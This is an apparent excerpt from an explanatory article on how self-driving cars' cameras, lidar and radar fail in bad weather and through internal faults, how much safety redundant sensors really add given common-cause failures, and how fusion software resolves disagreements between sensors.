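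Radio waves also bounce off smooth surfaces such as guard rails and tunnel walls. These indirect echoes arrive late and from the wrong direction, so the radar shows a vehicle where there is none. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025) uses these false detections, called ghost points, to locate real vehicles in tunnels. Its method models the shape of the tunnel, traces the reflections back and moves each ghost point to the vehicle that caused it. Because the waves can travel around a lorry by bouncing off the walls, the method can also locate a car that the lorry hides completely.

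Fog barely affects radar because fog droplets are only 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across, and radar waves are at least a hundred times longer. Raindrops can be millimetres across, so they do weaken the signal. Possenti and colleagues calculate the loss with an international formula in which it grows as a power of the rainfall rate. For 77 gigahertz radar in a downpour of 50 millimetres an hour, the formula gives roughly 18 decibels per kilometre. At that rate, an echo from 100 metres away keeps a little over 40% of its strength, compared with 5% for lidar in the fog example. A film of water on the radar's cover weakens the signal further.

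### Imaging radar

Newer radars, known as 4D or imaging radars, have many more virtual antennas, spread vertically as well as horizontally, so they also measure height. The four dimensions are distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and speed. Height information lets the software begin to distinguish a bridge from a stopped lorry, so it no longer has to discard every stationary echo.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review the research up to August 2026 in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*. They find that imaging radars still produce fewer and less evenly spread points than lidar, and their height measurements remain limited. These radars have the same blind spot for sideways motion as older ones, and reflections and interference from other radars still cause false and missing echoes.

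A typical radar also discards echoes below a threshold before passing data to the detection network, so a weak echo from a pedestrian may never reach the network. Some researchers therefore train networks on the fuller signal from before this step, which takes more data and depends more on the particular radar. The points that remain after thresholding also differ between manufacturers. Wu and colleagues warn that a network trained on one model of radar may learn patterns specific to that radar's processing and do worse on another.

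### Conditions compared

The table gives the usual effect of each condition on a sensor with no internal fault.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Noisy image, best where lamps or headlights reach | Works well, with no sunlight to compete with | No effect |
| Low sun | White-out around the sun, weak contrast elsewhere | More noise and shorter range | Almost no effect |
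| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Weak echoes, false points near the car | Almost no effect |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens, low contrast, reflections on the road | Shorter range, gaps where the road is wet | Moderate loss, more from a wet cover |
| Snow | Flakes and covered lane markings | False points from flakes, shorter range | Usually works until snow or ice coats the cover |
| Dust | Low contrast | Points from the dust itself, objects hidden behind it | Small effect until dirt builds up on the cover |
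| Blocked lens or cover | Loses part or all of the view | Loses a sector of the view | Weaker signal, shorter range |

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on real recordings from bad weather, describes how images lose visibility, lidar returns become sparse and unstable, and radar holds up better but gives only coarse shapes. In thick fog a car may therefore detect that something is 60 metres ahead and closing quickly, but not whether it is a motorcycle or a van.

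All three kinds of sensor have weaknesses, and none works well in the conditions in the last row of the table. Wet snow can coat the covers of all three on the same trip.

### Waymo's sixth-generation sensors

Waymo's newest cars carry 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and microphones that pick up sirens, according to Waymo (2024). They have less than half as many cameras as the previous generation. Each camera has a 17-megapixel sensor, so fewer of them can cover the surroundings than with the 5- or 8-megapixel sensors Waymo gives as the alternative.

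Several features of Waymo's cars address the weaknesses above. Cleaning systems remove rain, grime and ice from the cameras, and Waymo can change the cleaning equipment for colder cities. Short-range lidars around the car add precise distances to the camera images, which helps when someone opens a car door or a cyclist passes close by. Waymo also reports that it has redesigned the lidar to reduce distortion near highly reflective signs and to penetrate road spray better. The cars use imaging radars with new software for rain and snow.

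Neither announcement gives detection rates in any of these conditions. Waymo says the overlapping views reach up to 500 metres, but range in clear air is a poor guide to range in fog. By the same formula as before, a lidar that can detect a target at 500 metres in clear air would lose it at about 67 metres when visibility is 100 metres. A lidar with a tenth of that clear-air range would lose it at 24 metres, so ten times the range in clear air gives less than three times the range in fog. Waymo also describes its radar as working in "all lighting and weather conditions", but Wu and colleagues caution that radar is not immune to rain and snow.

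### Faults inside the sensors

Sensors also fail for reasons unrelated to weather. Possenti and colleagues sorted the known problems of all three sensors by cause and wrote software that simulates them in recorded data. They use "fault" more broadly than ISO 26262 does. Their hardware, calibration and software categories fit the standard's definition, but their environmental category consists of performance limitations.

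| Category | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Simulated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels | Ageing laser, worn scanner | Amplifier losing strength | 26 |
| Environmental | Glare, raindrops | Fog, wet road | Ghost echoes | 34 |
| Calibration | Lens drifting out of focus | Unit shifted on its mounting | Beam pointing off its intended axis | 9 |
| Software | Failed colour processing | Lost or misordered data | Late list of detected objects | 16 |
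| Combined | Moisture in a cracked lens | Worn scanner in fog | Heat-warped housing plus ghost echoes | 9 |

Of the 94 simulated problems, 51 are purely internal. The count reflects what researchers have described so far and does not measure how often each problem occurs on the road. Radar has only three hardware entries, compared with 15 for cameras, partly because it is mechanically simpler and partly because few people have studied its failures. The combined problems are even less certain because the engineers derived them by pairing single faults.

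Some internal faults are hard to notice because the sensor keeps producing plausible data. Vibration can turn a lidar slightly on its mounting. A turn of half a degree shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away sideways by 87 centimetres, enough to place a cyclist at the edge of the lane on the wrong side of the line. When the drift is gradual, the car keeps driving while the positions measured by its sensors slowly diverge.

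Timing can also fail silently. The Milan software can delay camera and lidar data by up to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly 11 metres. It can also simulate a crash in the program that passes on a sensor's data. A lidar or radar then delivers an empty scan, which the driving software could mistake for an open road unless it also checks that the road surface is present. A camera keeps repeating its last good picture, so a pedestrian who steps out afterwards will not appear in it, even in good light.

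## How much safety does a second kind of sensor add?

If a camera freezes on its last picture, a lidar covering the same stretch of road can still detect a pedestrian who steps out afterwards. Two sensors therefore miss fewer people than one. The size of the reduction depends mainly on how often both miss the same person, which is much harder to measure than how often each sensor misses someone.

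### Duplicate, diverse and complementary sensors

Engineers use "redundancy" loosely for three arrangements. Duplicate sensors are copies of one device and protect mainly against a fault in one unit. Diverse sensors, such as a lidar and a radar that both measure the distance to a van, can also help when conditions stop only one of them from working. Complementary sensors supply different information, so if one fails, its information is lost.

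The same pair of sensors can be diverse for one task and complementary for another. A camera and a lidar can each detect a person standing 30 metres ahead, but only the camera can read a traffic light. The number of sensors on the roof is therefore a poor guide to redundancy, which engineers have to assess for each task.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a lidar also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one sensor doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. In that case, adding the second sensor cuts the car's misses by a factor of 1,000.

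Suppose each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in clear air and 1 in 10 in fog, and the car meets 1% of its pedestrians in fog. Each sensor's average miss rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, which is 0.0011, or about 1 in 900. Multiplying the two averages gives a joint miss rate of 1.2 in a million, but this is too low because fog affects both sensors at the same time. If their misses are otherwise independent, both sensors miss 1 pedestrian in 100 million in clear air and 1 in 100 in fog. The true joint rate is then 0.99 × 0.00000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000, which is 83 times higher. The second sensor cuts misses by a factor of only 11, and nearly all the remaining misses happen in fog.

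A radar with a similar average miss rate to the lidar's would help far more. Suppose it misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in any weather, ten times the lidar's miss rate in clear air. The camera and radar would then both miss about 1 pedestrian in 900,000, roughly 90 times fewer than the camera and lidar. These miss rates are invented, and real radars have more trouble with pedestrians. The example shows why a designer may prefer a second sensor that is mediocre in all conditions to one that is excellent except when the first sensor also struggles.

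The best sensor to pair with a camera also depends on the local weather. Future Transport News reports that lidar often copes better with dust than with dense fog, so it should back up a camera better in a dusty city than in a foggy one.

### Common-cause failure

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one event or weakness disables several supposedly independent parts together. The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for such failures numerically. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each sensor's failures comes from causes that disable all the sensors at once, and that the rest occur independently. If each of two sensors fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately βp + ((1 − β)p)².

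The table applies this to two sensors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000.

| Shared fraction (β) | Both sensors miss | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91-fold |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 10-fold |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2-fold |

The improvement cannot exceed 1/β, however good the individual sensors are. The fog example corresponds to a β of about 9%. At a β of 10%, a third sensor exposed to the same shared causes would lower the joint miss rate by less than 1%.

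For industrial equipment, engineers typically assume a β between 1% and 10%. They often choose the value from a checklist that scores how well the designers have separated the parts, because shared failures are usually too rare to measure β directly. The model is also crude, since it uses one β for all conditions. A car may have excellent double coverage on a clear day and very little in fog.

A self-driving car's sensors share much more than the weather.

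| Shared cause | How it can affect several sensors | What reduces the link |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fog weakens camera images and lidar echoes, and wet snow can coat every cover | Radar for fog, heaters and wipers for snow |
| Training data | Camera and lidar networks learn from the same recorded drives, which may include few wheelchair users | Separate recordings and deliberate collection of rare cases |
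| Computer | One overheated computer stops processing all the sensor data | A second computer |
| Power | One failed supply switches off several sensors | Separate supplies and wiring |
| Mounting | A knock to a roof unit turns the camera and lidar inside it together | Separate mountings, or checks against fixed landmarks |
| Cleaning | An empty or frozen washer tank leaves every lens dirty | Separate tanks and pumps |

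The catalogue by Possenti and colleagues lists at least nine problems that can affect all three kinds of sensor, including dirt, timing errors and crashed communication software, but it doesn't record whether they affect all three at the same time. Rain usually reaches the whole car at once, while a software crash may stop only one sensor. Salt and humidity slowly corrode the seals on all three kinds of housing, so sensors of the same age may start to leak in the same winter.

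### Do independently built systems fail independently?

Software raises a similar problem. In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the output is chosen by vote. They hoped that the teams would make unrelated mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment they presented in 1985. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program took simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as expected if the versions failed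 independently. Two of the inputs each caused eight versions to fail. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who had never met made mistakes on the same ones.

When supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed the experiment. The result rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but it did not show that separate versions are useless. A group of versions that vote usually still outperforms a single version, by a margin that depends on which versions it contains.

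In the NASA study *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue more generally that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

Different neural networks also make many of the same mistakes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human*, trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. For letters it was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. Of the factors they varied, training data had the largest effect, while changing a network's design or starting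 values made almost no difference.

Another experiment used groups of five networks, each of which recognised about 91% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six letters in a million. In the test, all five were wrong on 4 letters in 100, roughly half the error rate of a single network.

Giving each network a different view worked better. When five networks looked at three-dimensional digits from different angles, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Each network was wrong about 25% of the time, but all five were wrong together only about 3% of the time, roughly an eighth as often. This favours adding a second kind of sensor over adding a second network to the same camera. But the digits were a toy problem, and the researchers caution that their findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar.

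For two systems that each fail at rate p and have an error correlation of ρ, one study estimates the joint failure rate as ρp + p², nearly the same form as the beta-factor model. Under this estimate, even a correlation of 0.01 means that a second system can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of 100. The lowest correlations measured in the study were at least 0.1 in nearly every test.

### When should one sensor's warning stop the car?

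A car with two sensors needs a rule for what to do when only one reports a hazard. It can brake if either sensor reports one, or only if both do. With three sensors it can follow the majority. The table gives the results when each sensor misses 1,000 of every million real hazards and raises 1,000 false alarms in every million checks of an empty road. The last two columns assume that 10% of each sensor's errors come from causes that affect all the sensors.

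| Rule | Misses, if independent | False alarms, if independent | Misses, 10% shared | False alarms, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Brake if either of two reports a hazard | 1 | 2,000 | 101 | 1,900 |
| Brake only if both report it | 2,000 | 1 | 1,900 | 101 |
| Brake if two out of three report it | 3 | 3 | 102 | 102 |

The "either" rule nearly eliminates misses but doubles the false alarms, and the "both" rule does the reverse. Two-out-of-three voting keeps both kinds of error low, but it requires a third sensor that can do the same job as the other two. Shared causes of error remove much of the benefit under every rule, and they raise the misses under two-out-of-three voting from 3 to 102.

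False alarms can accumulate quickly because the road ahead is clear most of the time. A car that checks it ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. At 1,000 false alarms per million checks from each sensor, the "either" rule would produce 72 false alarms an hour. Designers can require a hazard to appear in several checks in a row, but this delays braking, and in the dusk example the car had to start braking within 0.9 seconds.

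A US inquiry gives some idea of how false alarms affect driving. In February 2022 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla 25,731, with some overlap. Typically, a car with driver assistance switched on lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds on a fast road, although the lane ahead was empty. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the investigators found no collisions.

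The lack of collisions is plausible for moderate braking. Suppose a car loses 15 miles an hour in two seconds, and the driver behind reacts after a second and a half and then brakes equally hard. The gap shrinks by about 10 metres. At 70 miles an hour, a driver keeping a two-second gap is 63 metres behind, though a tailgater could hit the car. A driverless car would also have nobody to press the accelerator.

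Some of Tesla's data matched its switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. A shadow returns no radar echo, so a car that needed both sensors to agree would probably have ignored it. This does not prove that removing the radar caused the braking, because complaints also rose around a recall and news coverage, and Tesla changed its software in early 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and to 3 in the first half of 2026. Radar also gives false alarms, and older units react to bridges. The agency added that closing the inquiry did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects.

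### Mobileye's two separate systems

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, has based a safety argument on multiplying miss rates. It divides a car's sensors into two groups, cameras in one and radar and lidar in the other, and each group builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye describes the chance of missing a critical object as "the product of missing the object in each subsystem separately". Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this design with the usual industry approach of feeding all the sensors into one model, which the company regards as complementary. According to the same paper, Mobileye ran two fleets of test cars, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar.

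The main attraction of redundancy is that each subsystem can meet a less strict target, which takes less testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for less than one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. Checking this directly would take over a billion hours of driving, or about a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. The paper instead proposes three subsystems that vote by majority. The chance of a dangerous error is then at most 6cp², where p is the chance that one subsystem makes a given kind of error, either a miss or a false alarm. Any two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The 6 comes from three possible pairs and two kinds of error. If c is close to 1, a p of 1 in 100,000 is enough, and testing each subsystem takes on the order of 100,000 hours.

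*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) sets a target of 10 million hours between failures and requires 10,000 hours from each of two subsystems. Multiplying the two figures gives 100 million hours, which leaves a tenfold margin in case the failures aren't fully independent. An article on MacSurfer describes a similar calculation, in which two systems with 30,000 hours between failures each yield about a billion hours together, but questions whether their failures are independent.

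In the fog example c is 83. If it stayed at 83 as the subsystems improved, each would need about nine times as much testing (roughly the square root of 83), which would be manageable for Mobileye. But c may rise as the subsystems improve. If engineers eliminated every miss in clear air, the two sensors would still both miss 1 pedestrian in 100 in fog, and the overall joint miss rate would stay at 1 in 10,000. When a fixed share of failures has a common cause, c equals β/p, so it grows as p shrinks. With a β of 9%, meeting the billion-hour target would require a p of about 1 in 540 million, which would eliminate most of the saving in test driving.

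Mobileye argues that different sensors fail independently because they make different kinds of mistake. Bad weather affects cameras but affects radar much less, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Mobileye argued in 2017 that the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar tends to report ones that are not there. These false reports would also slow the car, making an emergency stop safer.

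The fog-chamber tests by Bijelic and colleagues support only part of this. The lidars produced false points, but in thick fog they also failed to detect a bright panel. A camera and a lidar can therefore miss the same person. Adding radar to the second group helps, because fog barely affects it. But the radar may then have to detect a pedestrian with little help from the other sensors, and it has trouble telling a person crossing the road from a parked van. Neither radar nor lidar can read the colour of a traffic light, so there is no second system for that task.

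Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares using two kinds of sensor to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The phones probably wouldn't crash together, but both can lose their signal in the same tunnel.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) looks for shared misses directly by running a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded scenes. It sorts each object by whether both detectors found it, only one did, or neither did. If each detector misses 10% of objects and the errors are independent, both should miss the same 1%. If they both miss the same 5%, c is 5. Distance is one likely cause of shared misses, because a far-off object returns few lidar points and covers few camera pixels. The count of shared misses can be too low, because it includes only objects that people labelled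 in the recordings and leaves out any too faint for them to notice.

Proving that the remaining correlation is small enough is much harder. Gottschalk and colleagues show that the uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. To confirm that two subsystems with failure rates of 1 in 10,000 have a correlation no larger than 1 in 10,000, engineers need on the order of 100 million trials, about as many as they would need to test the combined system directly. Without that data, they have to rely on their judgement about the physics and the design to argue that the subsystems are independent.

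### Waymo's combined system

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has argued for combining the sensors instead. In a 2026 talk reported in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*, he said Waymo's sensor types are "not backups to each other". Each type has its own neural network, and the car merges their outputs into one picture of the road. By contrast, Mobileye has described its two subsystems as working "as backups to each other instead of as complementary systems".

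Dolgov's best-known example comes from a dust storm in Phoenix, where the camera image showed almost nothing but the lidar picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. He also showed people climbing over a concrete barrier at night and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. In each case the lidar supplied information that the camera had lost, which most people would call a backup. His remark makes more sense as a description of the design, in which every sensor contributes all the time. Waymo itself calls the combined picture "redundant" and says the sensors have complementary strengths.

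A separate lidar and radar system could also have detected the pedestrian in the dust storm, so that case does not show which design is safer. A combined system can add up two weak signals that a separate system might discard, but one error in the shared software can affect everything the car perceives. Waymo also selected Dolgov's examples. They show that lidar sometimes sees what a camera cannot, but not how often this happens or how often every sensor struggles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying that more sensors bring higher performance but also more complexity.

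Shashua claims that a car with merged sensors has to stop driving immediately when one fails. Dolgov's talk included a counterexample, a Waymo car with a tree branch stuck on a sensor. The wipers could not remove it, and the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

That car had to recognise that it had lost a sensor. Possenti and colleagues warn that methods for combining sensors can hide a failing one without identifying it. If the remaining sensors are good enough for ordinary traffic, the car may drive normally for weeks without redundancy. The two independent sensors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 have a joint miss rate of 1 in a million. If one is dead 1% of the time and the car does not notice, that rate rises to 11 in a million.

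## How are the sensors combined when they disagree?

A camera and a lidar that cover the same stretch of road often detect different objects. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, by researchers at Queen Mary University of London, compared camera-only and lidar-only detectors on 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Both detectors found 38% of the objects, neither found 31%, and only one found the remaining 31%. The lidar detector alone found 22.4% of all objects, and the camera detector alone found 8.6%. Many of the objects were far away or partly hidden, but even within 10 metres the two detectors disagreed about almost a quarter.

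Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the car's surroundings. The software has to settle disagreements between sensors many times a second, and an extra sensor adds safety only if the software usually settles them correctly.

### Clocks

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour towards a pedestrian. Its camera network estimates that she is 50 metres away, and its lidar measures 46. Before comparing the two distances, the software has to make sure they describe the same moment. A camera takes its picture almost instantly, but a typical spinning lidar takes a tenth of a second to complete a turn, during which the car moves 1.3 metres. The software timestamps each reading using a shared clock, then shifts the lidar points to where they would have been when the camera took its picture. It can correct for the car's own movement fairly accurately because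 the car measures its own speed. Correcting for an oncoming van is harder because the software has to estimate the van's speed first.

Engineers can shrink the correction by triggering the camera just as the laser sweeps through the camera's field of view. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) describes a roadside rig that does this with two lidars and three cameras. Its builders tried three trigger delays for each camera and checked how well the lidar points lined up with the people, bicycles and cars in the images. The best delays included 30 and 65 milliseconds, and a car at 30 miles an hour moves 47 centimetres in the 35 milliseconds between them.

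Engineers who check only a vehicle's estimated position can miss a timing error between its sensors. *FREE-LIVO* (2026) compares programs that track a moving platform's own position from lidar, camera and motion-sensor data. In its tests, delaying the camera data by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds increased one established program's position errors but caused no consistent change in two others. *FREE-LIVO* suggests that the lidar and motion data may have kept these two on course and masked the misplaced camera data.

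### Mountings

The software also needs each sensor's exact position and angle on the car, which engineers call its extrinsic calibration. Heat, vibration and stress on the mountings slowly change these angles. If the camera's angle is off by half a degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears about a person's width to one side of her lidar points.

*MambaFusion* (2026) treats half a degree of drift in sensor alignment as realistic for cars in use. In its tests, a detector that combined camera and lidar kept 96.7% of its normal score at that error, and 98.1% with an added module that learns to realign the two sets of data. At 2 degrees, the module roughly halved the drop in score.

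*FlowCalib* (2026) compares a lidar turned 3 degrees relative to the car with a camera turned 3 degrees the other way. Both create the same mismatch between the sensors, but detection suffers more when the lidar has turned, probably because most detectors take objects' positions from the lidar. At 50 metres, a 3-degree turn shifts the lidar's measurements by 2.6 metres.

A car can re-estimate these angles as it drives by comparing what its sensors observe. One bad estimate, perhaps from an almost empty road with little to compare, could misalign sensors that were fine, so *CalibSwitch* (2026) keeps each new estimate separate from the stored values that the detector uses and replaces those values selectively. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, calls calibration and synchronisation an "often overlooked" part of fusion and urges researchers to test their methods with realistic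 errors in both.

### Matching

Next the software must decide whether the two readings belong to the same object. The camera estimate has a typical error of 5 metres and differs from the lidar's figure by only 4 metres, so the software pairs them. If the nearest lidar points in that direction were at 30 metres, the gap would be four times the typical error, and the software should treat those points as a different object.

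Matching errors are most likely when objects are close together. If the lidar points at 46 metres came from a litter bin and the woman was standing 4 metres behind it, the software would label the bin a pedestrian. It would then track a stationary pedestrian at 46 metres and treat that distance as accurate to within 10 centimetres.

### How far away is she?

The usual way to combine two distances is inverse-variance weighting. Each reading gets a weight of 1/σ², where σ (sigma) is its typical error. With an error of 5 metres for the camera and 0.1 metres for the lidar, the weights are 1/25 = 0.04 and 1/0.01 = 100. The combined distance is

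(0.04 × 50 + 100 × 46) / (0.04 + 100) = 46.0 metres,

with a typical error of 1/√100.04, or just under 0.1 metres. The camera shifts the answer by less than 2 millimetres.

The combined distance is reliable only if the stated errors are accurate. If the camera network wrongly gave its own error as 0.1 metres, the two readings would have equal weight and the formula would give 48.0 metres, with a typical error of 0.07 metres. That is 2 metres too far, with a smaller stated error than either reading alone. The lidar's stated error can also be wrong. If a timing fault made its data 0.3 seconds old, the car would have moved 4 metres closer in the meantime and the woman would be 42 metres away. The formula would still give 46.0 metres, and the true error would be about 40 times the stated one.

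The combined distance then updates the woman's track. The classic tool for this is the Kalman filter, which weights a prediction and a new measurement in the same way. A tenth of a second later the car has moved 1.3 metres, so the filter predicts 44.7 metres, with a typical error of perhaps 0.3 because she may have moved too. If the lidar now measures 44.5 metres, with a typical error of 0.1, the measurement gets 90% of the weight and the new estimate is 44.52. A measurement of 35 metres would be about 30 typical errors away from the prediction, so the software would normally leave it out of this track and start a new one, in case somebody else has stepped out.

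### Is anyone there?

Sensors can also disagree about whether there is a pedestrian at all. To combine their estimates, the software converts each probability to odds. Suppose the camera network gives a 20% probability of a pedestrian (odds of 0.25 to 1) and the lidar network gives 95% (19 to 1). If a pedestrian was as likely as not beforehand, and the two networks' errors are independent, the combined odds are 0.25 × 19 = 4.75 to 1. That is a probability of about 83%, so the car should brake.

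Even odds are too high a starting point, because any given patch of road is usually empty. If the odds beforehand were 1 to 99, the same evidence would leave the probability below 5%. Software therefore usually gathers evidence over several scans, but successive scans from one sensor aren't independent either, since a phantom caused by a reflective sign can appear in every scan. Treating three lidar scans at 19 to 1 as independent would turn odds of 1 to 99 into a probability of nearly 99%.

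Wrong confidence values do as much damage here as they do with distance. If the lidar network is overconfident and outputs 95% when it should output 60%, the combined figure is 83% instead of the correct 27%, and the car brakes for something that probably isn't there. A blinded camera causes the opposite mistake. If low sun washes out the picture and the camera network outputs 1% because it detects no person, combining this with the lidar's 95% gives 16%, and the car drives on. A camera that cannot see the spot provides no evidence either way, so its figure should be 50%, which would leave the lidar's 95% unchanged. Much of the difficulty of fusion is in determining whether a sensor detected nothing because the road is empty or because its view was blocked or washed out.

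### Raw data, features or finished detections

Engineers can combine sensors at three stages of processing.

| What the software combines | Main advantage | What happens when one input is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, with image information attached to single lidar points | Keeps faint evidence from both sensors | A misaligned camera labels the wrong points, and where the lidar gets no echo the image information has nothing to attach to |
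| Learned features on a shared overhead grid | The network learns which clues belong together | Bad features can distort what the good sensor contributed |
| Finished detections from separate detectors | An error stays in one detector's list, where engineers can trace it | Each detector has already discarded its weak evidence, and a rule has to choose between two lists |

*SARFusion* (2026) notes that point-level methods usually need accurate calibration and perform worse when the lidar data is degraded. Many newer systems instead combine features, which are sets of numbers that a network computes to describe edges, textures and shapes. One network estimates how far away each camera feature is and places it on a grid of the ground as seen from above. Another places lidar features on the same grid, and a third processes the two together. Because the camera's distances are estimates, a camera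 feature can be placed in the wrong cell.

How the network combines the sensors' features affects how an error spreads. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) describes two simple methods. Placing the two sets of features side by side lets noise from a rain-covered lens into the combined description. Multiplying them can erase an object that one sensor misses entirely, because that sensor's features for the object are near zero.

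Combining features usually gives the best results when all the sensors work. In the Queen Mary tests, four detectors that combine features scored between 67.3 and 72.1 on mean average precision (mAP), a standard 0 to 100 score for how completely and accurately a system detects objects. Merging finished detections scored 66.7, barely above the 65.5 of the lidar detector alone. One likely reason is that a pedestrian who scores 0.4 with each detector is dropped from both lists if the cut-off is 0.5, although the two weak signals together might have been convincing. Mobileye accepts this kind of loss by using two complete and separate models of the road, so that errors in one stay separate from errors in the other.

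Networks that combine features usually learn how much weight to give each sensor. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* that these weights depend on what the features look like, not on whether the sensor is working properly at that spot. A water droplet on one patch of the lens can therefore distort the combined view well beyond that patch. A single reliability score for the whole camera is too coarse, because lowering it for one droplet also discards a traffic light in the clean part of the picture. Tao and colleagues train their network to estimate reliability cell by cell, using pictures and scans that they damage artificially so that they know where the damage is.

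The Queen Mary researchers calculate each sensor's reliability in advance. Their map gives each cell of the overhead grid one reliability score for the camera and one for the lidar, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. Adding the map to the four detectors raised their detection scores by 0.1 to 1.3 points, with the smallest gain for the detector that already adapted its weights best. Engineers can inspect the map before a car goes on the road, which is hard to do with weights inside a network. But the map doesn't directly include weather or light, and the researchers built it from missed detections only, so it doesn't show whether a sensor tends to detect objects that aren't there.

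### "Which one wins?"

In August 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe because of "sensor contention", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk argues lidar and radar make self driving cars more dangerous*. When they contradict the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" He was answering Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had asked why a car should not include lidar when a solid-state unit costs $500. Musk added that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to increase safety.

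A second sensor adds errors as well as information, and if the software cannot tell them apart, the errors may outweigh the gain. Musk had made a narrower version of this argument in private messages in 2021, which Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He also conceded that cameras with a high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. His complaint was therefore partly about the coarse radars of the time.

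Fusion sometimes turns a correct detection into an error. *Eliminating Cross-modal Conflicts in BEV Space for LiDAR-Camera 3D Object Detection* (2024) shows a scene in which the lidar detector was right on its own, but the camera's uncertain distances led the combined detector to report an object that wasn't there. In another scene, the camera detector found a small object, but the lidar had only a few points on it and the combined detector missed it. Poor calibration makes such conflicts more common because it puts the evidence from one object in two places.

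Hand-written priority rules can also fail. In the nuScenes recordings, always following the lidar would miss the 14% of pedestrians and 17% of traffic cones that only the camera detector found. Always following the camera would miss the 21% of pedestrians and 24% of trucks that only the lidar detector found. Giving each sensor a fixed level of trust has much the same problem, since the better sensor changes with the object, the distance and the weather. Professor Milford, quoted by the transport research organisation iMOVE Australia, thinks that combining sensors is sensible but that this intuition can fail in one-in-a-million situations. For example, on a curved highway, lidar can make an oncoming car seem to be on a collision course.

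Removing the lidar would end the disagreements but leave the camera's errors undetected. A camera can mistake a reflection in a mirror for a vehicle where the lidar detects empty space. This conflict indicates an error, and the method in *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* looks for such conflicts by measuring how similar the two sensors' features are. ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026) reports an example from a Waymo talk, in which image-recognition software mistook a red balloon in front of a traffic light for a red signal. A lidar cannot measure colour, but it could show that the balloon was closer than the traffic light.

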